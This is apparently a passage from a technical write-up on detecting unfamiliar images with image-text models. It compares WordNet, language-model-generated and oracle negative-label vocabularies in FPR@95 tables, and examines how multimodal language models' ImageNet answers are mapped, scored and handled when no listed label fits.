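NegLabel takes its negative labels from WordNet. By default it keeps the 10,000 words least similar to the known names. Selecting them takes a few minutes on one graphics card. Checking a picture against them adds less than 1% to the model's time per picture and doesn't change which known name the picture gets.

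Words far from every known name are unlikely to cause an image of a known class to be rejected by mistake. But "elephant seal" is close to "sea lion", so this procedure would tend to leave it out, even though it is the word needed in the example.

Negative labels that are too close in meaning to a known class cause the opposite mistake, in which the check rejects images of that class. *NegRefine* (2025) notes that CLIP often gives a specific label a higher similarity than a general one. If "daisy" is a known class and a negative label names one species of daisy, a photograph of that species may match the negative label better and be rejected. WordNet also contains many names of particular people, places and organisations, which take up space in the list of negative labels without naming a kind of object.

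### The test on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared sources of negative labels on eight models that match images with text. None of these models had any training specific to ImageNet. The researchers tried:

- No negative labels, with the best of seven scores for each model, including MCM, maximum logit and energy.
- 5,000 words from WordNet, chosen as NegLabel does. This number worked better here than the default of 10,000 for seven of the eight models.
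- EOE, a method that shows a language model the whole list of known classes and asks for 500 categories outside it. EOE also adds a penalty to the NegLabel formula.
- Near siblings. For each known class, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, wrote 20 names of things that look similar but are not on the list. For "German shepherd" these might include "Dutch shepherd", and for "cash machine", "ticket kiosk". After the team removed duplicates and listed names, about 19,600 labels remained.
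- The 522 correct names of the things in the test images.

The table gives FPR@95.

| Model | No negative labels | WordNet | EOE | Near siblings | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 79.7% | 73.4% | 33.6% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 63.3% | 21.5% |
| AIMv2-L | 82.9% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 60.6% | 15.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-H/14 | 76.3% | 77.3% | 69.0% | 55.1% | 9.2% |
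| PE-Core-L/14 | 76.2% | 74.8% | 66.7% | 55.5% | 8.2% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5% | 71.1% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 71.8% | 74.0% | 66.6% | 55.6% | 7.8% |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8% | 68.9% | 64.6% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Average | 77.8% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 58.6% | 13.8% |

Training on captions does not by itself solve the problem, since without negative labels these models accept more of the unknown images than ordinary classifiers do. Ordinary classifiers accepted 69.7% on average, each with its best detector. Using WordNet's words as negative labels lowers the caption-trained models' average by only 3 percentage points, and it makes two of the models worse. Using the near siblings lowers the average by 19 points and improves every model, but even SigLIP2-g still accepts half of the unknown images.

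EOE's results also vary a lot. When the researchers repeated the request to the language model, the average FPR@95 had a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 for the near siblings.

The best list depends on how the unknown images relate to the known classes. These are averages over the same eight models, with the eight ordinary classifiers for comparison:

| Test set | WordNet | Near siblings | Both lists | Ordinary classifiers |
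|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 69.7% |

The WordNet list works much better on images of plants, probably because it includes so many plant names. The list of near siblings does badly on them because few of the thousand ImageNet classes are plants, so few of their lookalikes are plants either. A user who doesn't know what kinds of images to expect would be safest using both lists.

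On NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, ordinary classifiers with a post-hoc detector are still 13 to 17 points better than the word-based models with both lists, though the comparison somewhat favours the ordinary classifiers because their figures again use the best detector for each set. The advantage of near siblings on Fi-ImageNet-1k may come partly from how the set was made. The word-based models did not train on ImageNet's labels, so they are less likely to repeat its labelling mistakes. GPT-5.4 also described the images for the annotators who named them, so the siblings it wrote may match those names unusually well.

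### Is the vocabulary the limit?

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' representations, meaning the numbers the encoders produce, are good enough to solve Fi-ImageNet-1k, and that only the right vocabulary is missing. The NegLabel columns of their table support this, because each photograph's encoding is the same under "WordNet", "near siblings" and "correct names", and only the words change. If SigLIP2-g encoded elephant seals and sea lions identically, no choice of words could separate them. Since the correct names bring its FPR@95 down to 6.0%, its encodings must contain most of the distinctions the test requires.

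This is true even though nobody could have known the 522 names in advance. The team calls the result a lower bound and doesn't offer it as a usable detector. It has the same role as the oracle that Li and colleagues trained.

The conclusion fits some models better than others. CLIP-B/16 accepts a third of the unknown images even with the correct names, so its representation is a serious limit too. Models with low error rates in the last column generally also have low error rates when they use near siblings, which suggests that better encoders help regardless of the vocabulary.

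A more complete vocabulary might not close the 45-point gap between the near siblings and the correct names. The list of correct names is complete for this test, but it is short, and every word on it names something in the test images. A list meant for any unknown image would need far more words, and each could draw similarity away from known images. The threshold would then have to fall to keep accepting 95% of the known images, which would let more unknown ones through.

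The team's own results show signs of this. Merging ten sets of answers from GPT-5.4 gave them an average of 74 siblings per class. The average FPR@95 rose from about 59% with 20 to 40 siblings per class to 60.9% with all of them, even though the full list must cover at least as many of the outside things as a selection from it. Adding 20,000 WordNet words to the usual siblings raised the average from 58.6% to 62.8%. On NINCO, by contrast, FPR@95 kept falling as the lists of siblings grew, from 49.9% with five per class to 40.6% with sixty.

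A fairer test of coverage would add the 522 correct names to the 19,600 siblings and measure how much of the improvement remains, but Rozumnyi's team doesn't report one. The images also suit a method based on names, because the annotators kept only images whose contents they could name.

Negative labels are most useful to someone who can predict which unfamiliar subjects will appear in the images. The owner of a classifier for seaside animals can add "elephant seal" and "Galápagos fur seal" in a minute, without any photographs. Someone who runs a public website has no list of likely subjects, and a language model's guesses are only a partial substitute.

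### Models that write their answers

A multimodal language model accepts pictures as well as text and writes its answer in words. It could answer "elephant seal" without anyone first putting that name on a list. But to compare such a model with ordinary classifiers, researchers have to match its answers to ImageNet classes.

In 2026, Kisel and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, using their own corrected labels:

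- Forced list: the prompt contains all thousand class names and tells the model to answer with one of them. Any other answer counts as wrong.
- Forced list with mapping: the prompt is the same, but a text encoder replaces an answer outside the list with the most similar class name.
- Open answer with mapping: the model names the main object freely, and the text encoder finds the most similar class name.

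| Model | Forced list | Forced list with mapping | Open answer with mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 82.4% | 77.6% |

A fifth model, PaliGemma 2, couldn't take a prompt as long as the list and scored 47.9% with open answers. On the same images, SigLIP 2 scored 87.1% and EVA-02 90.0%.

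A model's measured accuracy can depend on how researchers map its open answers to class names. Earlier researchers searched the answers for the exact class names and found that models always did worse with open answers than when they had to choose from a list. When a text encoder did the mapping, two of the four models did better with open answers. GPT-4o's open answers scored 72.6% with one encoder and 77.6% with another.

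Other details of the test also affected accuracy. On a sample of 625 images, LLaVA-OneVision scored 52.0% when it answered with class names but only 14.2% when it answered with class numbers. In another test, GPT-4o gained almost 4 points when each request contained ten pictures from the same class instead of a random mixture, because it tended to give them all the same label. Once trained, an ordinary classifier labels each picture separately, so this grouping does not affect its accuracy.

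Wrong labels in ImageNet make these models look less accurate than they are. Volkov and colleagues found that when models were scored against ReImageNet's corrected labels, the accuracy of multimodal models rose by 5 to 6 points, while that of ordinary classifiers rose by at most 1.2.

Mapping each answer to the nearest listed class allows a fair comparison of accuracy, but it again limits answers to the thousand classes. GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not one of them, for a picture that the annotators had labelled "albatross" and "mountain". Mapping can correct this answer by replacing it with the nearest listed bird. But it would also replace a correct answer of "elephant seal" with a wrong label, most likely "sea lion".

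### When no listed answer fits

The annotators found no listed class in 1,345 of the 31,250 images. Kisel's team counts any answer on these images as correct, which adds just under a percentage point to GPT-4o's accuracy and means that declining to choose a label doesn't affect a model's score. But the team also recorded how often each model answered with something outside the list despite its instructions, which gives some idea of what models do when no label fits.

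| Model | Answers outside the list, one valid label that matches ImageNet's | Answers outside the list, no valid label |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 23.6% | 42.5% |

All four models answered outside the list more often when it had no valid label for the picture, so their answers give some indication of whether an image is unfamiliar, but a weak one. If every answer outside the list counted as a rejection, GPT-4o would accept 96.6% of the clear known images and 83.6% of the images without a listed class. A ResNet-50's confidence performs similarly on Fi-ImageNet-1k, although the images are different. Some listed answers for the second group may be right, because the annotators sometimes missed a listed object.

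An answer outside the list is usually not a refusal. About 35% of GPT-4o's answers outside the list were fragments of a listed name, and only 6.4%, or about 105 in the whole test, amounted to "I don't know". Even if all of these refusals had been for the 1,345 images without a listed class, GPT-4o would have declined on fewer than 8% of those images. Qwen3-VL never declined, and the other two models did so about three times each.

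Kisel and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice test on 625 images. Each question offered ImageNet's official label and three random labels that did not fit the image. According to the corrected labels, the official label was wrong for 88 of the images, so those questions had no right answer. GPT-4o still chose the official label 99.6% of the time over the whole sample, which is all but two or three images on average, so it must have picked the wrong official label for at least 85 of the 88.

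This is more reasonable than it sounds, because a wrong official label usually resembles the picture more than three random words do, and the prompt required a one-letter answer with no option for "none of these". People forced to choose also settle for the nearest match, as the experiments with fooling images showed. When the corrected label was also an option, GPT-4o chose it about half the time on images with a single valid label, but there were only 36 such images and some of the corrections may be wrong.

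These results reflect how closely the models follow instructions as much as how well they recognise images. The instructions restricted answers to the listed labels, so a model that followed them perfectly would always choose one, even if it recognised an animal that isn't on the list, such as an elephant seal. The test also used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

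A prompt can easily give a model the option that a fixed list of labels lacks, which is to answer that none of them fits. When Rozumnyi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the candidate images for Fi-ImageNet-1k, they gave it the thousand class names but told it to answer "nothing from provided classnames", followed by a specific name of its own, if it was unsure or the subject wasn't on the list. They did not score these answers. A proper test would also have to count how often the model gives that answer for an image that does show one of the thousand classes.
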